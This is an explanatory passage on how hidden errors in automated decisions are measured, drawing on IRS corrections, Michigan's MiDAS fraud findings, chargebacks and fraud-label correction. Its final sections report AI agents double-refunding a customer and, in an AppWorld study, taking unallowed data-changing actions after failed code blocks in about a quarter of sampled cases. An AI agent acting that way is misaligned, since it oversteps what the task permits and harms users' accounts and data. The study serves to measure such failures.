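Even if most people get past each step toward an objection, most wrong decisions may never draw one. Suppose 70% of wronged people notice the error, 80% of those know they can object, 60% of those think it worthwhile, and 80% of those manage to do it. Only 27% of wrong decisions then lead to an objection. If 5% of all decisions are wrong and nobody objects to a right one, 3.7% of the decisions without an objection are wrong, so in this example the lack of an objection is only weak evidence that a decision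 was right.

Silence is also common. For tax year 2010, the IRS mailed 3.8 million notices to people whose returns did not match the income that employers, banks and others had reported. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Preservation of Fundamental Taxpayer Rights Is Critical* estimates the response rate at 45%. Some of the people who never replied presumably owed more tax, but the IRS could learn how many only by checking their cases.

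### Tax corrections that went undisputed

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organization within the IRS that helps taxpayers, has checked cases in which the taxpayer did not complain. A US taxpayer who claims a child as a dependent must give the child's Social Security number or a similar identifier. If the name and number do not match official records, IRS staff look for the right number in the return and its attachments, but not in the agency's other files. If they don't find it, they remove the child and any related tax credits from the return, and the IRS sends a notice. Although staff are involved, nobody considers whether the family is entitled to the credits.

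The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2011 Annual Report to Congress* examined these corrections for tax year 2009. The IRS later withdrew all or part of 55% of them after taxpayers supplied the right details. About 150,000 taxpayers got their refunds, after an average delay of nearly three months.

The researchers also sampled 105 returns for which the IRS had not issued a full refund by August 2011. By the time they examined the accounts, 38% had received a refund or other adjustment, and 62%, or about 65 returns, had not. In 41% of the unadjusted cases, the IRS could have found the right number for every dependent in its own records. In another 11%, it could have found at least one. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is 12 percentage points. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimated that more than 40,000 taxpayers had lost at least $44 million in total.

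If silence were good evidence that the corrections were right, these shares would have been close to zero. Some taxpayers in the group may have disputed the correction without success rather than stayed silent, but their failure would hardly show that the correction was right, since the agency's own files contained the missing number.

It is debatable whether these corrections were errors. In the cases that the IRS had withdrawn, the most common mistake was a miscopied digit. The IRS was right to remove the child under the rule that a return must contain a valid number, but wrong by the standard of what the family was owed. The study used the second standard, and so did the IRS whenever a taxpayer phoned with the correct number.

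The 41% is probably too low, because a search of the IRS's records doesn't find every error. The same search would have resolved only 56% of the corrections that the agency had already withdrawn. If it works equally well for people who stayed silent, about 73% of the corrections to their returns were wrong (41 ÷ 56). That assumption may not hold, since people who phone the IRS could easily differ from people who don't.

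The figures also give a rough estimate of the share of errors that withdrawn corrections reveal. Taxpayers recovered about 150,000 refunds, and the records search found about 40,000 more that they should have recovered but had not. Withdrawals therefore revealed at most 79% of the errors, and perhaps nearer 70% after allowing for those the search missed. That is still a much higher share than in US health insurance, where insurers reversed only about a fifth of wrong prior-authorization refusals. The difference is probably because taxpayers easily notice a smaller refund and can often restore it by giving the right number over the phone.

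The IRS has made little use of this signal. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Notices*, the IRS rejected a recommendation to measure how often it withdraws each type of correction. It replied that its records show whether a taxpayer received a correction and whether the tax later fell, but do not show for certain that one caused the other.

In 2025, Congress changed the rules for such notices, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The law required the IRS, by May 2026, to accept disputes in writing, electronically, by phone or in person. From November 2026, notices must identify the specific change more clearly, and by May 2027 the agency must begin testing certified or registered mail. If the law works, more wronged taxpayers will object, and withdrawals will rise even if the IRS makes no more mistakes than before. An analyst who looked only at withdrawals could wrongly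 conclude that the IRS had become less accurate.

### Refunds frozen by a fraud filter

A later study contacted people who had stayed silent. IRS filters select returns that an identity thief may have filed, and the agency freezes the refund until the taxpayer proves their identity. It sends one letter, and if nobody responds, it presumes that a thief filed the return and keeps the refund frozen.

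The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* reports that the filters selected 4.1 million returns in 2021, and that more than 61% of them were legitimate. This official false-alarm rate seems to leave out legitimate taxpayers who never replied, by counting all unanswered returns as fraudulent. The other 39% would be about 1.6 million returns, which is also the number that the IRS archived with refunds still frozen.

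To test that presumption, the researchers selected about 88,000 people whose frozen returns looked genuine. For example, each had wages on an employer's form and had claimed a refund the following year that the filters did not freeze. On December 1, 2023, nearly three years after the frozen refunds first became payable, the Taxpayer Advocate Service wrote to almost 4,000 of these people offering help with the identity check, and it wrote again about a month later. The recipients still had to meet all the usual requirements. The remaining 84,000 or so received no letter and served as a comparison group.

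| By December 2024 | Sent letters | Not sent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Proved their identity | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Received the refund | 4.4% | 2.2% |

In the group that received letters, 121 people contacted the Taxpayer Advocate Service, and 62 of them proved their identity. Another 224 proved theirs directly to the IRS, for a total of 286. At the comparison group's rate, about 123 would have done so without a letter, so the letters probably prompted about 160 people to claim money that was theirs. By December 2024, 175 of the people who received letters had been paid a total of $3.8 million. The total number of replies is less certain because the study counted people who went directly to the IRS only if they proved their identity.

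The study doesn't show whether the remaining 93% were legitimate. About 1,100 people did not receive the letter, because they had changed address or for some other reason. Callers heard a message saying that a reply might take up to four weeks, which may have discouraged some of them. Staff also closed some cases too early. The 7.2% is therefore a minimum for this group, and it can't be applied to all 1.6 million frozen returns, because the researchers had chosen people who were likely to be genuine.

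People who proved their identity also had a higher median income than those who did not ($16,300 compared with $6,700) and had claimed larger refunds. An organization that learned about its errors only from people who responded would undercount the errors affecting its poorest clients.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended that the IRS send a second letter to everyone who did not reply, and a reminder whenever it paid a later year's refund while an earlier one remained frozen. The IRS adopted neither recommendation. It said that taxpayers can verify their identity by phone, online or in person, and that its online refund tracker now shows when they need to. It also said that the filters don't stop about 98% of refund returns and that looser filters would risk paying thieves. That is a reasonable defense of the filters, but it doesn't justify treating a failure to reply as proof of fraud.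 In the 2026 filing season, the IRS held another 2.6 million returns on suspicion of identity theft.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In a rare case, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined nearly every decision that people had not challenged. In late 2013 the agency had introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which could decide without human involvement that a person had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency then demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the original amount.

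The first warning came from appeals. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state's auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. This did not rule out the possibility that only innocent people appealed and that those who kept quiet were guilty.

The agency then reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for cases that nobody had appealed.

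| Unappealed fraud findings | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. If judges overturned the findings in 92% of those cases, as the audit suggests, appeals corrected about 4,600 wrong findings. The later review reversed about 44,000, so by this estimate appeals had caught fewer than one in ten of the errors.

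The overturn rate for appeals, 92%, was nevertheless fairly close to the error rate among the other computer-made findings, 85%. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the overturn rate was far higher than the share of refusals that inspectors found wrong, so there seems to be no general rule for converting an overturn rate into an error rate.

People in Michigan stayed silent partly because many never had a fair chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a second audit, the state unemployment agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

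A person could still owe money after a reversal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases the accusation and the penalty were wrong, but a demand for the overpayment alone might have been right. The agency also reviewed its own decisions, under considerable public pressure, so an independent reviewer might have reached a different total.

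The first round of Michigan's review of unemployment fraud findings overstated the final share that were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases in that round, or 93%, the figure in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). By May 2017, staff had reversed only 47.5% of the cases they had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the overall figure as 70%. Applying the 93% to all the unappealed cases would have overestimated the number of wrong findings by about 14,000.

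The cases that the agency referred to human investigators may have been different from the start, perhaps with stronger evidence of fraud, so we can't conclude from the table that the investigators halved the error rate. Even with an investigator involved, reviewers later reversed 44% of the findings.

In autumn 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that employees would begin double-checking the system's findings. By December 2023, it was planning to replace the old technology, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

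### What duplicate reports reveal

Re-examining tens of thousands of files is expensive. Researchers who study city services have found a cheaper way to estimate how readily people report problems. Several residents often report the same fallen tree or broken street, and *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) uses these duplicate reports to make the estimate.

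If a city receives no reports from a street, either the street is fine or nobody has reported the fault. Once someone reports a fault, the city knows it exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives depends on how readily people report such faults. An estimate of the reporting rate has to exclude the first report. The city knows only about faults that somebody reported, so including that report would give every neighborhood at least one report per known fault, even where people rarely report them.

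Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 known faults, and each fault stays open for 10 days after the first report. During those days, residents send 200 further reports in the first neighborhood and 50 in the second, so the reporting rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per fault per day. If reports arrive at random and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by that rate, which is 5 days in the first neighborhood and 20 in the second.

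A slow reporting rate also means that some faults never appear in the records. If a fault disappears by itself after a certain time, as when a neighbor drags a branch out of the road, the chance that somebody reports it first is

share reported = 1 − e^(−reporting rate × days the fault lasts)

For faults that last 10 days, 86% would be reported in the first neighborhood and 39% in the second. If both neighborhoods had the same number of faults, the first would appear to have more than twice as many.

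Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York City and more than 900,000 in Chicago. People reported problems sooner when the problems were more dangerous, but some neighborhoods reported comparable problems about three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates, a larger white population and higher population density. A city that sent crews wherever it received the most reports would therefore tend to favor richer areas, even if it treated every report equally.

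The method assumes that people are as likely to report a fault after somebody else has reported it as they were before. That may not be true if residents can see existing reports in an app or assume that a neighbor has already called. The method would then overestimate the delays, although the comparison between neighborhoods would still be sound if the effect were similar everywhere.

Most unreviewed decisions affect only one person, so they don't produce duplicate reports in the same way. But one fault in a program can affect many people, as the case of the physical therapist's unpaid claim suggested. Suppose a company discovers that a fault in its refund program wrongly refused 1,000 customers. It can use its logs to count how many of them had complained. If 80 had, the sensitivity of complaints for that fault was 8%.

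If the company learns of faults through complaints, it will know mostly about faults that customers tend to complain about, and its estimate of sensitivity will be too high. Faults that engineers find by other means, such as routine testing, give a fairer estimate.

### Customers who leave

Some people who never complain respond to an error by leaving. *Churn* means customers ending or abandoning their relationship with a business, and it can in principle reveal dissatisfaction that complaints miss. How well a company can measure churn depends on whether customers have to tell the company they are leaving.

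A subscription business, such as a phone company, records the date each customer cancels. These records need care, because a subscription can also end when a bank card expires and the customer doesn't notice. Customers of an ordinary shop don't cancel, so the shop has to infer that they have left from the time since their last purchase, and a gap that is normal for one customer may mean that another has left.

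Suppose one customer buys something every 30 days on average and another every 180 days, both at random. If both are still customers, the chance of going 90 days without a purchase is about 5% for the frequent buyer and 61% for the occasional one. A 90-day gap is therefore a fairly strong sign that the frequent buyer has left, but a rule that counted everyone as lost after 90 days would be wrong about most occasional buyers.

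*Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) presents a model that estimates the probability that a customer is still active. It uses the number of purchases the customer has made, the date of the latest one and how long the company has been observing the customer. Such a model can give a better count of departures, but it can't explain why customers left.

Satisfied customers often leave because they move house, find a lower price or no longer need the product. Customers harmed by an error may stay because they are tied to a contract, dislike the alternatives or have never noticed the mistake.

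Customers can stay with a company despite getting a poor deal. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a mobile phone company encouraged randomly chosen customers to switch to plans that would have cost them less. Over the next three months, 10% of them left the company, compared with 6% of customers who received no recommendation. The researchers suggest that the advice reduced customers' inertia and drew attention to their past usage. Low churn among customers who received no advice was therefore not good evidence that they were on the right plan.

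Errors can also raise churn by too little to notice in the total. Suppose 3% of a company's customers leave each month after a right decision and 6% leave after a wrong one. If 5% of customers receive a wrong decision, total churn is 3.15%. Fewer than one in ten of the departing customers received a wrong decision, and half of those would have left anyway. Halving the number of errors would reduce total churn to 3.075%, a change that a competitor's sale could easily hide.

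To tell whether wrong decisions drive customers away, a company needs to know how many of the affected customers would have left anyway. Comparing them with everyone else isn't enough, because regular customers deal with the company more often and so encounter more errors, but are also less likely to leave. Affected customers could then appear more loyal than the rest, even if every error drove some people away.

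Randomly assigning customers to two systems removes this problem, but the groups have to be very large. In the example above, a company would need about 840,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in one month's churn from halving its errors, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Tracking customers for longer would help if the effects of an error lasted, but it would delay the answer. For most companies, reviewing a random sample of decisions would be much easier.

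Some of the best evidence on how a service failure affects how much customers spend later comes from Uber. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Halperin, Ho, List and Muir studied 1.5 million riders whose trips had taken longer than the app predicted. Riders who arrived late spent about 5–10% less with Uber afterwards than similar riders whose trips had gone as expected. This figure is for late arrivals and does not carry over to wrong refunds or wrong answers. But it shows that customers can react to a failure by spending less without leaving, which a count of lost customers would miss.

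Halperin and colleagues also randomly assigned riders who had arrived late to receive an apology, an apology with a coupon for a future trip, or nothing. An apology alone did not reliably help, and repeated apologies could leave Uber worse off than sending nothing. The apology with a coupon worked best. Because all of these riders had arrived late, the differences in their later spending came from Uber's response. A company that starts sending coupons after bad experiences may therefore keep more customers without making fewer mistakes.

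## Chargebacks and payment disputes

Cardholders who find a fraudulent charge on a statement have more reason to complain than most wronged customers, because their bank can often get the money back. Each complaint leaves a dated record with an amount and a reason, and banks use these records to evaluate their fraud checks and train new ones. But the number of chargebacks doesn't measure how many payments a bank was wrong to approve, because card networks designed the process to settle who bears a loss, and cardholders also use it for missing deliveries, double charges and purchases they have forgotten.

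### From approval to final ruling

Suppose someone buys headphones online for $80. The merchant's bank sends the payment details through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the cardholder's bank, whose system approves or declines the payment. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a real system that has a few milliseconds to respond to an online payment. It checks details such as the balance and spending limit, applies rules that block obvious fraud, and approves every payment that passes. A statistical model looks for suspicious payments only after they have been approved.

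If the cardholder disputes the payment, the two banks can pass the loss back and forth several times. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The cardholder's bank files a chargeback and gives a reason. Mastercard moves the money from the merchant's bank to the cardholder's bank.
2. The merchant's bank accepts the loss or sends back evidence against the claim, which is called a second presentment. In the latter case, Mastercard moves the money back.
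3. The cardholder's bank accepts the loss or explains why the evidence is inadequate. This stage is called pre-arbitration, and some disputes skip it.
4. If the merchant's bank still refuses to pay, the cardholder's bank can ask Mastercard to decide.
5. Mastercard rules on the case, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

According to the payment processor Valitor, a merchant's bank that wants to contest a Visa fraud dispute goes straight to pre-arbitration.

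The table shows the time limits for a fraud dispute. Visa's limit for opening a dispute comes from ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, and Visa (2017) announced the later limits. A more recent guide from Elavon, which processes payments for merchants, lists the same limits. Mastercard's limits for opening and contesting a dispute come from *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit* and *Mastercard Chargeback Process*, two guides by Chargebacks911, which sells chargeback services. Mastercard's other limits come from its own guide.

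| Step in a fraud dispute | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder's bank opens the dispute | 120 days | 120 days |
| Merchant's bank contests it | 30 days | 45 days |
| Other bank answers in pre-arbitration | 30 days | 30 days |
| Arbitration | 10 days to request it | 10 days to answer |

A Visa fraud dispute reaches arbitration 190 days after the payment if everyone uses the full time allowed. Disputes about goods can start much later. Adyen's *Dispute timeframes* gives a maximum of 540 days in some cases, such as pre-orders and travel. When a travel agency cancels a service, the cardholder's bank generally has to wait 30 days before it opens a dispute, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021).

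The final ruling determines who pays but doesn't always establish what happened. Mastercard considers both the merits of the case and whether each bank followed the procedure. In pre-arbitration, a merchant's bank that does nothing for 30 days takes the loss. A merchant might let an $80 dispute go because contesting it would cost more in staff time, so a lost dispute is weak evidence that a thief made the payment.

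### Four explanations for one dispute

The same $80 payment could lead to a chargeback for four quite different reasons.

| What happened | Likely reason on the chargeback | Was the fraud check wrong to approve the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | Cardholder did not authorize the payment | Yes |
| The shop never sent the headphones | Goods not provided | No |
| The cardholder forgot the purchase | Cardholder did not authorize the payment | No |
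| The cardholder has the headphones but denies buying them | Cardholder did not authorize the payment | No |

The reason recorded for a chargeback helps separate merchants' failures from other causes. Mastercard sorts chargebacks into fraud, authorization problems, errors at the point of sale and other cardholder disputes, so a bank testing its fraud check can ignore everything outside the fraud category. But forgotten purchases and false claims mostly end up in that category too, because the cardholder reports what a victim of theft would report. The industry calls a deliberate false claim *first-party fraud* or "friendly fraud".

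Banks also record some thefts under the wrong reason, so ignoring the other categories misses some real errors. Counting chargebacks instead of payments can count the same payment more than once because, according to Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*, one payment can lead to several chargebacks for parts of the total.

Changes in the number of disputes are hard to interpret. Visa reported in April 2026 that it had processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. That increase could reflect more theft, more false claims or just more card payments. If the number of payments grew by more than 35%, the share of payments disputed fell. The networks' rules also affect the count. For example, Visa's 2017 changes included automatic blocking of disputes that do not meet the criteria for their category.

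### How common are false claims and unreported thefts?

Good independent figures on either question are hard to find. Companies that sell chargeback services publish estimates of false claims, but they have an interest in making the problem look large.

Merchants' successes in contesting chargebacks provide some evidence of error, but like appeals against insurance refusals, they cover only the cases someone contested. Suppose banks file 1,000 fraud chargebacks, and merchants contest 200 of them and win 80. Even if all 200 outcomes are right, the share of chargebacks that did not involve theft could be anywhere from 8% to 88%, because nobody examined the other 800.

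Researchers can learn about unreported theft by asking victims. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) includes a questionnaire on whether victims told their bank about the fraud and, if not, why. A separate question covers whether they tried to recover the money, which is useful because a victim might report a theft without seeking compensation. But such a survey misses people who don't know they are victims, such as cardholders who never noticed a $6 charge from a shop they had never used.

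### Quick answers from investigators and late ones from customers

Banks can find some fraud without waiting for cardholders to report it. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators call cardholders about the most suspicious approved payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. When they find a stolen card, they usually check its other recent payments. This gives the bank recent and fairly reliable information about which payments were fraudulent, but investigators can check only a few alerts a day.

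The bank finds out later whether all other payments were fraudulent, because cardholders read their statements at different times and disputes take time to process. After a set period, such as a month, the system treats every undisputed payment as genuine. With a one-month cutoff, a theft reported in the sixth week has already entered the training data as a genuine payment.

Investigators' answers come from payments the system flagged, so they contain far more fraud than usual. They show how often an alert is right, but not how much fraud the system misses. The late answers cover nearly all approved payments, but some of the payments marked as genuine are thefts that nobody noticed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each set of answers and combined the predictions. They tested this approach on more than 75 million online payments made over three years. They criticized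 most earlier research for assuming that a bank quickly learns the truth about every payment.

### What happens to 10,000 frauds

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a more recent paper by Dhama (2026) of Mastercard, models the losses at three gates between a fraud and a usable record of it. The bank must approve the payment (authorization), somebody must report it as fraud (reporting), and the report must arrive before the analyst needs it (maturity). The record may still be wrong even if the fraud passes all three gates.

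Dhama illustrates this with invented figures for a network that handles a million payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent.

| Stage | Frauds lost | Frauds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All frauds | | 10,000 |
| The bank declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report has not arrived yet | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The record is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

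A fraud might go unreported because the amount is small, the cardholder doesn't notice it, or the bank absorbs the loss without filing a report. Dhama includes false claims recorded as theft among the 200 wrong records. False claims can't be among the 10,000, which are all real thefts, so it makes more sense to treat the 200 as thefts recorded as something else. False claims would also increase the number of recorded frauds, not reduce it.

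An analyst who used only the correctly recorded cases would count 2,300 of the 10,000 frauds. That share is relevant to estimating how many frauds thieves attempt, but it understates how well the records reveal wrong decisions, because the bank correctly declined 4,000 of the frauds. It wrongly approved the other 6,000, and the records identify 2,300 of those, a sensitivity of 38%.

Waiting would only partly help. If all 1,500 late reports arrived and 8% of records were still wrong, the bank would correctly identify 3,680 of its 6,000 wrong approvals, or 61%. The 2,000 unreported frauds would still be missing. Collecting more payments of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the same kinds of fraud would go unreported.

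### Correcting for the missing frauds

Dhama proposes a way to estimate the true number of frauds from the recorded ones. A simplified version has three steps, shown here with the figures from the example:

1. Estimate the chance that a fraud passes each gate. Here the chances are 60% for authorization, 67% for reporting and 62.5% for maturity. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance of passing all three.
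2. Weight each recorded fraud by one divided by that chance. Each one then counts as four frauds, so the 2,300 become 9,200.
3. Adjust for wrong records. If 8% of the frauds that pass the gates are recorded as something else, dividing 9,200 by 0.92 gives 10,000.

To estimate only the number of wrong approvals, an analyst would leave out the authorization gate. The combined chance is then about 42%, so each recorded fraud counts as 2.4 and the adjusted estimate is 6,000. The arithmetic works perfectly here because the chances come from an example with a known answer, whereas a real network would have to estimate them.

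The full method estimates a separate chance for each payment from details such as the amount, the type of merchant and the cardholder's bank. It therefore gives more weight to a fraud reported by a bank that rarely files reports than to one reported by a bank that files them diligently. The adjustment for wrong records uses the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it can also handle false claims recorded as theft.

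Dhama adds a model that predicts how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, including payments that the bank declined or that nobody reported. The weighted cases then correct errors in those predictions. With enough data, the method gives the right overall fraud rate if, at each gate, either the estimated chances or the corresponding predictions are right. This safeguard depends on further assumptions.

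### Where the correction can fail

The method assumes that, among payments with the same recorded details, a fraudulent one is as likely to pass each gate as a genuine one. This assumption fails at the authorization gate if the cardholder's bank declined a payment because of an account warning that the network can't see. The network would then underestimate fraud among declined payments. The assumption fails at the maturity gate if banks process clear cases of theft faster than doubtful ones.

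The assumption is hardest to accept at the reporting gate, because people report payments they believe are fraudulent. Dhama suggests training a model on approved payments to predict which ones will be reported. But suppose a network approves 960,000 payments and receives 4,000 fraud reports. The average chance of a report is about 0.4%, so each report would receive a weight of 240. The 4,000 reports would then count as 960,000 frauds, one for every approved payment.

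The worked example avoids this absurd result by using the chance that a *fraud* is reported, which is two thirds. Nobody can learn that figure from the reports alone, because they leave out the 2,000 frauds that went unreported. A bank could estimate it by asking a random sample of cardholders to check their statements line by line, then counting how many of the frauds they found had already been reported. This would still miss some frauds, because people overlook charges even when asked to check.

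The method also requires an estimate of how often the records are wrong. Dhama suggests that in a typical network, 5–15% of the genuine payments with a record are marked as fraud and 3–8% of the frauds with a record are marked as something else, but gives no source for either range. The 5–15% is not the share of fraud chargebacks that are false. It also cannot apply to every approved payment, since 5% of about 950,000 genuine payments would be 47,500 false reports, far more than the number of frauds in the example. To measure the rates, Dhama recommends independently investigating a sample of payments, or comparing the original claim with the outcome after both banks have submitted evidence.

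The estimate becomes unstable when the chance of recording a fraud is very small. If a kind of fraud has a 1% chance of passing all the gates, each recorded case counts as 100 frauds, so one report more or less changes the estimate by 100. Dhama gives the example of a regional bank with 500 payments a month and an estimated 15% chance of reporting a fraud, so that gate has a weight of 6.7. The proposed remedy is to move a small bank's estimated chance toward the network average. If that raises the chance to 45%, the weight falls to 2.2. This makes the estimate steadier, but if the bank really reports only 15% of its frauds, the weight is a third of what it should be.

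Weighting can't recover cases that have no chance of appearing in the data. If a bank blocks every payment to a certain type of merchant, the network gets no reports about those payments and has to extrapolate from other types. An analyst counting wrong approvals can ignore blocked payments, but not a kind of theft that cardholders never notice. The estimate would either omit those thefts or rely on a guess based on thefts that people do notice.

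Dhama supports the method with proofs and invented examples but does not test it on real payments. Dhama says direct validation is impossible because the true answers are missing. That seems too pessimistic for approved payments, since a bank could call cardholders about a random sample of these payments, as investigators already do for suspicious ones. The model covers only theft by outsiders. It treats false claims by cardholders only as errors in the records, and it leaves out scams in which a criminal persuades the cardholder to pay.

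### Declined payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that blocking rules should be very precise so that they don't stop many genuine payments. Chargebacks can't show whether a rule meets that standard, because a declined payment is never charged back.

The number of wrong declines could be large. In Dhama's example, about 960,000 payments out of a million are observed. If the bank declined the other 40,000, and 4,000 of those were fraudulent, it turned away 36,000 genuine payments, or nine for every fraudulent one it stopped. Some of those 36,000 may have been correctly declined for other reasons, such as an empty account.

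Suppose the bank tightens its fraud check and stops 5,000 frauds instead of 4,000. If the other rates stay the same, the number of frauds it correctly records falls from 2,300 to about 1,920, an improvement of a sixth. The bank also turns away another 9,000 genuine payments, nine for each additional fraud it stops.

Wrong declines leave weaker traces elsewhere. A customer may call the bank or pay successfully with another card, but a thief with several stolen cards will also try another one. Dhama notes that banks sometimes learn about declined payments from police investigations or from cardholders who report attempted fraud. Those reports mostly confirm correct declines, so they are of little use for finding wrong ones.

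Selective labels are less of an obstacle here than in lending, because the cardholder usually knows who tried to make a declined payment. A bank could ask a random sample of cardholders with declined payments "Was this you?" and estimate the share of wrong declines from the replies. It would have to follow up with people who didn't answer, and a thief who had taken over the account could reply "yes". The survey would still be much cheaper than approving suspicious payments to see which are fraudulent.

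### Refunds that prevent a chargeback

Some disputes about approved payments also end before they become chargebacks. According to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, Mastercard first gives the merchant and the cardholder 72 hours to settle the dispute. If they don't, the formal process continues. Visa offers merchants a service for settling cases early, and some payment companies refund buyers under their own protection programs.

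Merchants have good reasons to settle, because contesting a dispute takes time and the networks can penalize merchants with too many disputes. The Paypers reports that Visa set its threshold for excessive disputes at 2.2% in 2025 and planned to lower it to 1.5% in April 2026. A shop with 10,000 payments and 180 disputes would have a rate of 1.8%. If it refunds 60 of them after an early alert, and the network counts only formal disputes, its rate falls to 1.2%, even though thieves made the same number of purchases and the bank's fraud check approved as many of them.

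Early refunds can also change which cases remain in the chargeback figures. A shop will probably refund disputes that it expects to lose and contest those where it can prove that the cardholder received the goods. Many real thefts would disappear from the figures while false claims stayed in, so precision would fall. A shop that refunded every small dispute without investigating would remove both thefts and false claims.

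If a merchant refunds a cardholder before a chargeback begins, the cardholder's bank can still preserve this possible sign of error by recording the original complaint and the reason for it. An early refund doesn't show that the complaint was true, so the bank would need to investigate a sample of refunded cases to find out how many involved a stolen card.

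## Later repairs to code, records and agents' actions

A chargeback begins when a cardholder objects, but some errors are found without any objection. Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds $40 for a missing parcel. The payment system is slow to confirm, so the agent sends the refund again and the customer receives $80. At the end of the month, the accounts team finds two refunds for one order and reverses the second. The support system still lists the case as resolved, and the customer may not have noticed either payment.

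A *downstream correction* is a later change that a person or program makes to the result of a decision because the result was wrong. The person affected often doesn't know about it. An ordinary revision follows a change in the facts or in someone's plans. If a customer moves house and the shop updates the address, the old address was right when the shop recorded it. A reversal on appeal also differs from a downstream correction, because somebody asked for it. Downstream corrections can reveal errors in the customer's favor, which rarely lead to complaints.

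### Repairs in the back office

In CX Network's *The CX metric every AI-first service team needs*, Nixalkumar Patel, a product manager at LG Electronics, proposes measuring these repairs with a "post-resolution rework rate", the share of AI-resolved cases that later need corrective work by the customer, an employee or another department. The rate leaves out cases whose observation window is still open, because a case that has just closed has had no time to go wrong. The window should last until the company can verify the outcome, which for a refund would be after the money should have arrived.

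The rate combines two signals that can miss errors for different reasons. Corrective work by customers is mostly repeat contact, which depends on customers speaking up, while the rest of the corrective work depends on staff noticing a mistake. A company would learn more by reporting the two separately. Patel gives no figures for how many errors either signal detects.

He expects the hardest step to be linking a repair to the original decision. The second refund may have a new case number, and the accounts may show only that $40 came back. Unless staff also record the original case and the reason, an analyst can't tell a correction from an ordinary payment.

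How many errors the accounts team catches depends on what it compares. Matching refunds with orders reveals two refunds for one parcel. But if the agent refunds a parcel that had arrived, the records show one order and one refund, so matching them reveals no error. The team would also miss smaller double refunds if it checked only amounts over $100. Cutting the team's hours, like hiding a contact button, would probably lower the rate of errors caught without preventing any mistakes.

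### When an AI agent resumes a half-finished task

AI agents often act by writing and running short blocks of code. One block might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and place an order. If the third step fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error message. It then rewrites the block and runs it again, which can repeat the steps that worked.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often this does harm. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other apps for testing agents. In these runs, they found 1,917 episodes in which a block failed after at least one instruction to change data. They randomly sampled 100 of the 1,403 episodes with models released before 2025 and 100 of the 514 with models released in 2025 or 2026.

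AppWorld can replay a run exactly, so the researchers ran the recorded code again and copied the databases before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. Differences between the first two copies showed whether part of the block had taken effect. Differences between the second and third showed what the agent had changed in its later actions, which the researchers call the *continuation*.

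Two AI annotators independently judged each continuation. They counted an action as harmful if it changed data in a way the task didn't allow. Such an action could repeat something already done, delete unrelated data, or do something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The annotators agreed about harm in 169 of the 200 episodes, and the researchers used the databases to settle the rest. As a check, one researcher labeled 60 of the episodes on which the annotators had agreed without seeing their labels, and reached the same result in 59.

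The researchers confirmed from the databases that part of the block had taken effect in 145 episodes, and they could tell whether harm followed in 143 of these. Harm followed in 30. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimated a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). The failed block may not have caused all of this harm, since an agent can also order the wrong product through ordinary bad planning.

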